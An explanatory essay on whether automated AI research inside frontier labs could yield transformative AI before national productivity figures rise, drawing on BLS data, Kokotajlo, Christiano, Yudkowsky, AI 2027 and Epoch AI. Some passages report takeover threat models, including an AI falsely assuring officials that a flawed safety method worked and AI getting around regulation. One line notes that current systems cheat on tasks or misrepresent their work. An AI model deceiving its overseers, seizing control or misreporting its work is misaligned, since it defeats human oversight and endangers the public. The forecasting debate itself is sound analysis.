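# Could AI transform the world through automated AI research before the wider economy shows gains?

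## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about how near it is, and one common argument that it is distant rests on economic statistics. Firms have had capable AI systems for several years, but the productivity of whole economies is still growing at an ordinary pace. According to this argument, a technology about to transform the economy should already have had a clear effect on productivity, so transformative AI cannot be near.

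In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo reports hearing the argument that if AI is going to raise world output a great deal within a few years, it should be raising it at least a little today. That reasoning is sensible for a technology that spreads gradually and raises output across the economy as it spreads, but it fails if the acceleration starts inside a few companies. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, might use their own systems to improve AI before anyone else gets much out of them. Very capable systems could then arrive while hospitals, builders and banks still worked much as before. The change would barely show in national statistics, because an industry's productivity gain counts there roughly in proportion to its sales relative to GDP (Hulten's theorem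 gives the exact rule).

Kokotajlo's objection is more general. Economic growth lags behind the AI capabilities that cause it, because someone has to design the products, build the factories and compete with established firms. Other consequences of AI may depend on different capabilities and have different lags. Anyone who infers the date of one consequence from the date of another has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the lags are similar. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that growth could come before or after the other consequences, and he calls his own arguments inconclusive. But ordinary productivity figures cannot settle the question without a further argument about where AI's effects begin.

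### What counts as transformative

Much depends on whether AI must already have affected the economy to count as transformative. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote one of the best-known forecasts of AI timelines, uses a conditional definition, which Kokotajlo quotes. She defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy now grows around 3% a year, so this means growth of about 30%, which would double the economy in under three years instead of more than twenty. If a lab trained such software and kept it in-house for a year, the software would meet Cotra's definition throughout that year without having raised GDP.

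Other writers measure AI's impact by economic growth that has already occurred. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if it does not. (Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.) David Roodman fitted a model to the long history of world output, and its median projection reaches infinity in 2047. Kokotajlo calculates from the same curve that around 2037 growth would be fast enough for any AI causing it to count as transformative. If transformative AI means AI that has already produced such growth, then by definition it cannot come before broad economic gains. Whether it could come first is an open question only if transformative AI is defined by ability, as in Cotra's definition.

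The conditional definition has its own drawbacks. Nobody can observe what would happen if everyone used a system wherever it was profitable, and the definition leaves out some cases that many people would want to include. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level system so large that it costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Few businesses could use it profitably, so it might well fail Cotra's test, yet it could be clever enough to get its way in politics. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this could come years before or after growth picks up.

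Kokotajlo offers a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output still appears to have been on its ancient trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The example shows that control of much of the world can shift without a jump in output. It is weaker as a guide to AI, as he concedes, because one could find other episodes that fit at least as well and suggest a different conclusion.

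### Productivity and its current growth

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery buys better ovens and its bakers turn out a fifth more bread in the same hours, its labour productivity has risen by a fifth. Total factor productivity (TFP, which some economists call multifactor productivity) is output relative to labour and capital combined. The ovens now count as an input, and TFP rises only by the part of the extra bread that the extra equipment does not account for. For the economy as a whole the two measures fit together approximately as follows:

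growth of labour productivity ≈ contribution of capital intensity + contribution of labour composition + growth of TFP

Capital intensity is capital per hour worked, and labour composition covers shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that American labour productivity grew 3.0% in 2024. Capital intensity contributed 1.1 percentage points, labour composition 0.3 and total factor productivity (TFP) 1.5, which do not sum to 3.0 because of rounding. TFP is closer than labour productivity to what people mean by better technology, but it also reflects economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. A rise in either measure therefore does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

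The same release gives these averages for the American private nonfarm business sector:

| Period | Labour productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Labour productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, so "flat" is the wrong word. But growth has only returned to its normal rate, which the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports as an average of 2.1% a year since 1947.

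The latest quarter looks stronger. Labour productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up 0.1%, according to the bureau's preliminary figures of 5 November, reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But single quarters are a poor guide. The annualised rate was 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, and the bureau has since raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. The third-quarter figure may well go up too, because the Commerce Department has raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). The change over a full year is steadier, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*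 puts it almost exactly at the post-war average.

TFP shows even less sign of a boom. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows TFP growing 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. If AI were already lifting the whole economy, one would not expect growth to slow in the most recent year, but a single year should not carry much weight, since growth swung from 3.9% to −1.1% during the pandemic years. The premise of the opening argument therefore holds in a milder form, which is that American productivity is growing at a respectable but historically unremarkable rate.

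### How much of the growth comes from AI

Even the modest pickup has more than one possible explanation. ColoradoBiz reported in January 2026 that economists saw AI investment boosting output while hiring slowed. That claim is partly about spending on AI rather than using it. Building a data centre adds to national output whether or not the AI it runs helps anyone work faster.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues against AI as the cause of the pickup in productivity growth. Luck notes that labour productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% since 2022, and he attributes the rise to slower growth in hours worked rather than faster growth in output. Through 2025, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly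 than in 2013–19, while output growth hardly changed. The slowdown in labour slightly more than accounts for the entire pickup in total factor productivity (TFP), leaving none to attribute to technology.

Luck's explanation is that many firms hoarded labour in 2020 and 2021, keeping more workers than they needed because they expected demand to rebound, and ran down the surplus from 2022. The industries that had hoarded most did cut back most, as they should have if he is right. Luck also tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted which industries compressed their hours after 2022, or which saw productivity accelerate through 2024. When he put hoarding and an AI measure in the same regression, only hoarding predicted the compression.

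He adds that output growth rose to about 5% a year during the internet boom of 1995–2000, against a norm of 3%, and that no such acceleration has happened this time. He also cites a version of TFP, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that strips out the effect of working existing people and machines harder. It grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5%.

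The industry comparison is the strongest part of this argument because it tests the AI explanation directly, but its figures stop at 2024, so it can't show what happened in 2025 or 2026. Luck himself says that his result excludes only effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024. His argument about hours describes them as falling, but U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that they rose slowly in 2025, by 0.4%. Running down a surplus of workers should also raise productivity only once, so the longer productivity growth stays above 2%, the less of it labor hoarding can explain. The San Francisco figure covers a single year of a volatile series.

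The disagreement matters for public budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline for the first time, and Luck estimates that the federal government could end up borrowing about $2.2 trillion more over a decade if the recent gains prove temporary. The disagreement matters less for judging how close transformative AI is. Even if AI caused the entire acceleration since 2022, its contribution would be 1.1 percentage points a year, which is large for an ordinary technology but very small compared with a tenfold increase in growth. Transformative AI does not show up in the national figures so far under either reading, and neither is much evidence about what is happening inside the labs.

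### What AI research consists of

Automated AI research means AI systems doing part or all of the work of improving AI. Frontier labs are openly trying to achieve this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages, and AI has progressed further in some stages than in others.

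Research begins with ideas, for example that a change in the training method will improve performance, and someone has to decide which ideas to test. Early evidence suggests that AI can help with this decision. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), in some cases more accurately than human experts. Researchers then turn an idea into an experiment, mostly by writing and debugging code and collecting or generating datasets. AI tools have advanced most visibly at this stage, and most of the benchmarks cover it, so outsiders know more about AI's skill at coding than at picking research directions.

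Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program. At large scale, staff spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and intervene by rule of thumb when a training run goes wrong. Chan and colleagues find little data on how well AI does this. Finally, researchers analyse the results, which suggest new ideas, and the cycle starts again. AI already produces charts for this stage and finds patterns across runs. Automation can be partial, with a model proposing hypotheses to a human team, or complete, with teams of AI systems carrying out every stage. As automation increases, people may spend more of their time checking that the AI systems designed and ran the experiments correctly.

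AI research depends on researchers, computing power ("compute") and data. A lab divides its compute among several uses. Experimental compute is used to test ideas and is separate from the compute for final training runs, which produce models for release. Inference compute runs models that the lab has already trained, whether they answer customers or do research. Automation could greatly change the mix of inputs because a lab can run more copies of an AI researcher for as long as it has the compute, whereas it has to find and hire human researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also note that a shortage of compute could reduce any acceleration, because the additional researchers would still need compute to test their ideas.

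The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a common measure of how capable AI models are, which productivity statistics do not measure. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The score can be used to compare models released years apart, but a given rise does not correspond to a fixed gain in economic output.

### Three views

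Forecasters who look at the same productivity figures make different predictions. On the labs-first view, automated AI research could produce transformative AI before broad economic gains appear. On the economy-first view, broad automation of ordinary work will come before automated AI research or will matter more. On the common-limits view, whatever holds AI back in ordinary work will also hold it back in AI research.

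## The case that AI laboratories change first

Kokotajlo wrote his essay against GDP as a metric in 2020, nearly two years before ChatGPT, and it still gives more reasons than most later work to expect decisive events before faster growth. Apart from AI, none of the technologies he considers (space mining, fusion power, 3D printing) seems likely to speed up the world economy within twenty years. Faster growth would then be an effect of better AI, so using GDP trends to predict AI is like using temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. He lists eight ways the point of no return could come before growth picks up, and allows for others he has missed.

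### Why decisive events could come before growth

One of his reasons is that the skills that win political or military contests may be easier to develop than the skills needed to speed up a whole economy. Another is that new abilities tend to appear first in systems too expensive to replace ordinary workers, though a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day to run a single very clever one.

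A takeover could also take less time than getting new products into use. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés needed only two years to conquer Mexico. The AI Alignment Forum version of Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) includes a later addition from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who suggests that regulation might stop AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the regulation.

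Kokotajlo thinks an AI system might not have to seize power openly if it could neutralise the few people warning about it, for instance by assuring officials that a defective safety method had worked. Many senior people would probably already be saying the same. A company or government project that dismissed the risks could also use AI without goals of its own to win the argument. AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer deal with the risks. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market, so technology that could raise growth would never reach the economy. A catastrophe may also be easier to cause than a boom. Kokotajlo says dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. When a commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that those same powers are also trying to make the world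 richer, Kokotajlo explained that by acceleration he meant growth of 9% a year or more.

Only two of the eight scenarios are directly about AI improving quickly. In one, all the important skills are closely related. AI goes from doing nothing important to doing everything badly and expensively, and soon afterwards to doing everything well and cheaply, so the economy has little time to respond in between. Kokotajlo calls the other an R&D tool "sonic boom". AI improves the tools of research so fast that, by the time one system has lifted growth above 3%, researchers have built several better ones, and one of those soon brings about the point of no return. He illustrates the general idea with a world in which annual growth jumps from 3% to 300%, because far more powerful AI arrives while firms are still deploying robots and self-driving cars invented years earlier.

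Of these scenarios, the "sonic boom" is the closest to the labs-first view. Most of the others could happen even if AI never accelerated AI research. The list therefore supports Kokotajlo's general conclusion, that growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes decisive, more strongly than it supports the claim that labs will change first. He argues that with so many scenarios, at least one is more likely to happen before growth accelerates. That is correct, but someone could also write a long list of ways for growth to come first, and the essay doesn't assign probabilities to either set of scenarios.

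### Objections to the essay

The most serious objection Kokotajlo considers is that there are far more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so at least some extra growth should come first. He replies that accelerating growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then it could well have automated enough to make at least one point of no return possible. This shows that faster growth and a point of no return could arrive close together, but not that the point of no return would come first. Growth could also rise by a smaller amount before automation reaches 30%.

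A related objection is that big commercial uses of AI should come before anything decisive, so their absence in 2020 was evidence against short timelines. On this view, the value of AI companies would be a better measure than GDP. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and calls the market value of the leading AI projects a "significantly better proxy" than world output. He answers the complaint that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure by saying he would rather have a vague definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else.

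In the forum comments, Matthew Barnett supported this case by quoting a textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on how technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first, because firms have to pay for costly restructuring. This is a good reason to expect productivity to lag behind AI. But the lag would apply to any technology with wide uses, so it is weak evidence about whether AI research will accelerate in the meantime.

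In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo also reports that Paul Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano reasoned that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past technologies, so firms could deploy each system before a substantially better one existed. This objection applies specifically to the "sonic boom", which needs new systems to arrive faster than the economy can absorb the old ones. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his position much. He did take seriously Christiano's separate objection to the parallel with European conquest. By then he was also making a stronger claim than in 2020, that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates.

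### The sequence in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents the idea as a month-by-month story, written after about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model that is good at many things and especially good at AI research. *AI 2027* gives three reasons for this strength: OpenBrain concentrates on research skills, it can train the model on its own large codebases, and automatic feedback is easy to produce for coding.

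Each later model does more of the research, and the outside world learns about it late:

| Date in the scenario | Inside OpenBrain | What the public and the economy notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | Coding and research agents begin to change those professions | Unreliable personal assistants that few people use |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up work on algorithms | OpenBrain releases Agent-1, and some people automate routine parts of their jobs |
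| Late 2026 | The company releases a version of Agent-1 that is ten times cheaper | Stocks rise 30% over the year, junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top human experts at research engineering | OpenBrain does not release it; outside the company, only some officials and Chinese spies know its full abilities |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 fully automates coding | Very few people have access to the newest systems |
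| June–July 2027 | Most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | A smaller Agent-3 goes on sale, new apps flood the market, and hiring of new programmers nearly stops |
| August–September 2027 | AI overtakes the best humans at AI research | The White House grasps what is happening, but the public has not heard of Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | Staff and officials argue over whether Agent-4 is safe to use | A leak causes a public backlash; unemployment is up 1% over twelve months, still within its historic range |
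| December 2027 | Superintelligence, better than the best humans at every cognitive task | GDP is "ballooning" |

The wider economy also changes in this story, but without access to the best AI systems. By October 2027 AI is doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although it has also created some jobs, and economists still disagree about its effects. OpenBrain says it is keeping Agent-2 to itself because the model is dangerous and the company wants to concentrate on research. The public gets only a weaker version of Agent-3, four months after Agent-3 automates coding. In May 2027, government officials are relieved that neither model is on sale, because this gives them some time before any job losses.

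In the *AI 2027* scenario, GDP booms only nine months after coding is automated and about four months after AI overtakes human AI researchers. Perhaps three quarterly GDP reports would come out in those nine months. Physical industry takes longer. OpenBrain's successor model starts to transform the economy when the public gets it in 2028, and by the end of that year new industrial zones are producing a million robots a month. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, AI might have automated enough of the economy to survive without people as early as 2030.

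AI research can run ahead of the wider economy only if it does not depend too heavily on what the economy supplies, above all chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the alternative as a cycle that would take decades, in which slightly smarter AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips help make AI slightly smarter again. *AI 2027* argues that research can escape this cycle because smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, and better algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020. Sceptics answer that finding better algorithms itself takes computing power.

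The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that events will go this way. Its authors say that the part up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than what follows, because from 2027 the effects of AI on its own development start to compound. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid acceleration had already moved to 2028 by publication. In a later revision, described in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the authors moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. A delay of several years is only weak evidence against the predicted order of events, which is what matters for the labs-first view.

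### Why labs might automate their own research early

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research "may well be automated before most other work". Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that the work is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, that automating it would give a company a major competitive edge, and that AI companies have unmatched data and expertise about their own workflows.

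Digital work suits AI because a model can do it without a robot, a vehicle or a laboratory bench. AI research is digital work, unlike nursing or construction, but so are accounting and customer service. Having clear measures of success also sets AI research apart. An AI system can change a training method, run the program, see whether the new model scores better and learn from the result, whereas a management consultant may wait years to find out whether the advice worked. This advantage varies across research tasks. Even in *AI 2027*, choosing which questions to study is hard to automate, because feedback takes longer and there is less data to learn from.

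Competition gives AI labs a motive to automate their own research first. A bank that automates its paperwork saves money, but a lab that automates its research may also get better models sooner, and can use those to improve the next ones. Labs also have the means, because they decide what their models learn and have records of how their own staff write code, run experiments and fix failures. By contrast, to train a model for hospital work, a lab would need data that belongs to hospitals.

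Labs also don't need to persuade an outside customer. A hospital has to buy a new system, connect it to its records, satisfy regulators and retrain staff before using it. A lab can use a model as soon as it is good enough, even before release. Chan and colleagues note that labs use the relevant systems internally first, and that they can use an improved system in research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Labs still have to check the output and find the computing power to run the models, but they avoid most of the delays that make Kokotajlo expect growth to lag.

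These arguments explain why labs would try to automate AI research early and might succeed, but they do not show that AI can already do the whole job. Chan and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

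OpenAI's target falls at about the same time. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company had an "internal goal" of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but allowed that it might not get there, the Irish Examiner reports. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier labs are deploying more capital as a share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets, so a target is weak evidence of when something will happen, but it is better evidence of where they will direct their effort. That matters because part of the argument is that labs will deliberately train their models to do AI research.

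### Three claims of different strength

The most modest claim is that labs use AI first, meaning that they hand over more of their own work to more capable systems, and earlier, than most other firms do. The evidence for this is already good. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. But heavy use does not necessarily speed up research. If AI writes code in an afternoon that used to take a week, but the experiment then waits a month for computing power, the project finishes only slightly sooner.

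A forecaster could accept every claim about how heavily labs use AI and still doubt that research will speed up first. That stronger claim requires AI software to improve noticeably faster than it would without AI's help, before productivity accelerates in the wider economy. The time researchers save on individual tasks would have to speed up the whole process, including experiments, decisions about what to try next, and training runs that can last three months or more.

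The strongest claim is that transformative AI arrives before today's systems and their near successors have raised output broadly. For this to happen, AI research has to accelerate enough, or for long enough, to produce systems able to transform the economy in that time. Even if a lab doubled its pace of research, broad economic gains could still come first if useful products spread quickly. The new systems' abilities also have to be broad. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or cyber operations long before it becomes superhuman generally, and that even generally superhuman systems might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

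In *AI 2027*, all three claims come true within about a year. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation of AI research over the next few years, but call the evidence that it could set off an explosive acceleration preliminary and sometimes mixed.

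## The case that the wider economy changes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano predicts that AI will already be transforming the economy before the most powerful systems exist. His forecast, as quoted by AI Impacts, is that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. "Complete" means that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, the forecast would be close to a truism, because output that doubles in a single year has almost certainly at least doubled over the four years ending then.

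Even this "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, roughly three times the present rate. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years. The economist Robin Hanson's view was closer to Bostrom's "slow" takeoff. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention making the next ones possible.

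### Why weaker systems might transform the economy first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI system, someone will build a weaker but still very powerful one. The weaker system might not double output in a year, but it could raise annual growth to, say, 50%, and he thinks it will probably arrive years rather than months before the stronger one. Investors have a reason to fund the weaker system, because if a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could radically change the world and earn six months of enormous profits.

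A commenter on the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which the forecast comes true. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table works this through with human output fixed at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
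| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The first one-year doubling starts only after that. But this result depends on how fast AI output grows. If it rose tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. Leaving aside growth in human output, the economy would have grown by about 12% over the previous four years, so the forecast would be wrong.

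Even a slow takeoff might give little warning. In the model's first year, AI adds 2.4% to output, and four years later output is doubling annually. Unremarkable productivity figures today are therefore weak evidence against transformative AI within several years, even for someone who agrees with Christiano.

His forecast is compatible with AI automating AI research, which he expects to happen gradually. He has described a possible sequence in which the whole field becomes twice as fast, then doubles its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. He thinks similar systems will be useful elsewhere in the meantime, so the economy can benefit before the research is finished.

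### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. He expected world output to stay roughly on trend until an AI system suddenly killed everyone.

He argues partly that regulation and slow adoption can keep a capable system from raising GDP. A company may be able to design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it. Cheaper building methods do little good where the law forbids building. Flawless machine translation would not remove most barriers to trade and migration, because language is only one of them. In Yudkowsky's example, the company that builds a world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

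Christiano answered by listing things AI could help people build, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block all this, but he thought it unlikely that every government would. He also didn't think large economic effects required very many adopters. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario it and its peers might grow to 10 or 20%.

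Yudkowsky also disputed the premise that a slightly worse system has only a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human brains but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. A nuclear pile does very little just below the critical point but sustains a growing chain reaction just above it. Christiano had already discussed chimpanzees in his 2018 essay. He argued that they were not optimized by evolution to be useful, whereas engineers will try to make every generation of AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows that a small design change can open up a very wide range of abilities.

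The argument from regulation is strong for housing and medicine but much weaker for software and ordinary office work. Yudkowsky himself named coding tools as a lightly regulated product whose income might jump. His argument is therefore better evidence that world output may not double in four years than that AI will have no large economic effect before superintelligence. Christiano's threshold is so high that his forecast could be wrong even if broad economic gains came first, as would happen if growth rose to 8% for several years and superintelligence then arrived.

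The forecast also requires firms to have the first widely useful systems long enough to double world output before the most powerful ones arrive. *AI 2027* leaves too little time for that, because superintelligence arrives nine months after AI fully automates coding. Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find bets that would settle their disagreement early. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but his view did not rule it out. A bet against it could pay him only after the catastrophe had happened.

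### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, put too much weight on AI's contribution to research and development (R&D). The first of the essay's three main steps is to estimate how much R&D has contributed to past growth.

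American labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, of which total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for 0.8 percentage points. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private R&D with about 0.2 points. For public R&D, Erdil and Barnett rely on a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, which comes to another 0.2 points. The share of R&D in labour productivity growth is then:

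(0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 20%

About half of the growth came from workers having more capital, and the rest from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and capital's contribution to growth was likewise about five times that of private R&D.

They conclude from this that AI would add more by replacing labour in general than by automating R&D. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they put at roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. They also consider estimates from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who assume that R&D drives all TFP growth. Even on those estimates, a 1% increase in R&D raises output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of labour.

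The 20% figure probably understates the role of research, because some capital investment happens only because of research. In the standard growth model, better technology raises the return on capital, so firms buy more of it. Counting that extra investment, using Erdil and Barnett's own figure for labour, raises the contribution of R&D from 0.4 points to about 0.7, or roughly a third of the total. That is still less than half, so their comparison holds, though by a smaller margin.

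Past shares may not be a good guide, because they describe decades in which the number of researchers grew slowly, whereas automation could multiply research effort many times over. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology used only to automate all R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which could more than double the present rate.

One published critique of the essay treats the historical share as possibly weak evidence and objects mainly to how the essay measures importance. The critic argues that even if broad automation adds more to GDP, automated research in AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons would add more to national power, and competition between states would push governments to prioritise it. Another critic points out that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to output. Barnett replies that he is not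 playing down technological progress. He thinks progress depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour as well as formal R&D, so broad automation would speed it up too.

### What research needs besides researchers

Automated AI research might be an exception to the historical pattern, because better AI could produce better AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett think that if researchers' effort were the only input, AI software would be about as likely as not to improve itself ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. But research also needs experiments, which use computing power. Experimental compute and AI software efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests to them that experiments are important to software progress. If so, the acceleration would stop when the labs ran short of computing power, and making more chips would require automation across the semiconductor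 supply chain and much of the economy behind it.

How soon this would happen depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI. They instead use Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of how easily American manufacturers substitute capital for labour. With the same degree of substitution, self-improvement would end before efficiency rose tenfold. A manufacturing estimate is weak evidence about AI research, but it is a reason not to assume that ideas alone will be enough.

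People who expect the wider economy to change first also note that software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools have automated parts of research without causing an explosion of discoveries. Critics reply that AI coding became good only recently, and that earlier tools still relied on human researchers, who take decades to train, can work hard for only a few hours a day and can keep only a few things in mind at once. This reply somewhat weakens the historical comparison, but research would still need just as many experiments.

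The critic who raised the issue of national power adds that Erdil and Barnett overlook a route between improving software alone and automating the whole economy. AI could improve chip designs, so that each new generation provided more computing power for research. This would ease the shortage without automating every industry, though someone would still have to manufacture the new chips.

### Which jobs AI can do first

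Third, Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it fully takes over R&D. They argue that a researcher's job takes much more than abstract reasoning, and that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will also be able to do most others.

Their main example is the medical scientist. O*NET, an American occupational database, lists 14 tasks for this job and ranks them by importance. Erdil and Barnett judged that reasoning alone was enough for 6 of the 14, such as writing articles and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. Other tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that also need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present.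 Much of the work needed more than reasoning.

This is a good argument against the idea that AI will automate science in general before everything else, but it is much less convincing for AI research, which doesn't require lab work such as preparing tissue samples. The critic concedes that AI research takes long-term planning, good judgement about what to try and skilled use of computers, but gives several reasons to expect early automation anyway. The first AI systems able to replace a remote worker may be expensive to run, so companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are very well paid. Exceptional ability also seems to matter more in research than in most jobs. And while a surgeon has to be reliable every time, a lab can benefit from a system that has one excellent idea among many bad ones, because the lab can test the ideas and discard the failures.

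The word "fully" also makes the claim weaker than it first appears. If AI takes over most of the coding and analysis while people choose the questions, research could speed up well before AI can do the entire job. The size of the speedup would then depend on the remaining human tasks and on compute.

### Value and order

Erdil and Barnett's title is about value, while the dispute with the labs-first view is largely about timing. Suppose that for two years AI triples the pace of research at a few labs and saves ordinary firms a little time on paperwork. The time saved on paperwork could easily be worth more money during that period, because many more people do paperwork than research. If the research then leads to systems that can do most office jobs, nearly all the value AI ever creates will come from broad automation. Erdil and Barnett would have been right about value throughout, even though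 the labs changed first and their research caused the broad automation.

Incentives can affect which change comes first, because companies tend to put effort where they expect revenue. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn more by automating ordinary tasks than by building systems with the reasoning ability of Nobel laureates. They also note that whoever pays for R&D usually captures only part of the benefit. This is less of a deterrent for a frontier lab improving its own models, because it can use the improvements in everything it sells and in its next round of research. A lab can also work toward both ordinary automation and advanced reasoning with the same general model.

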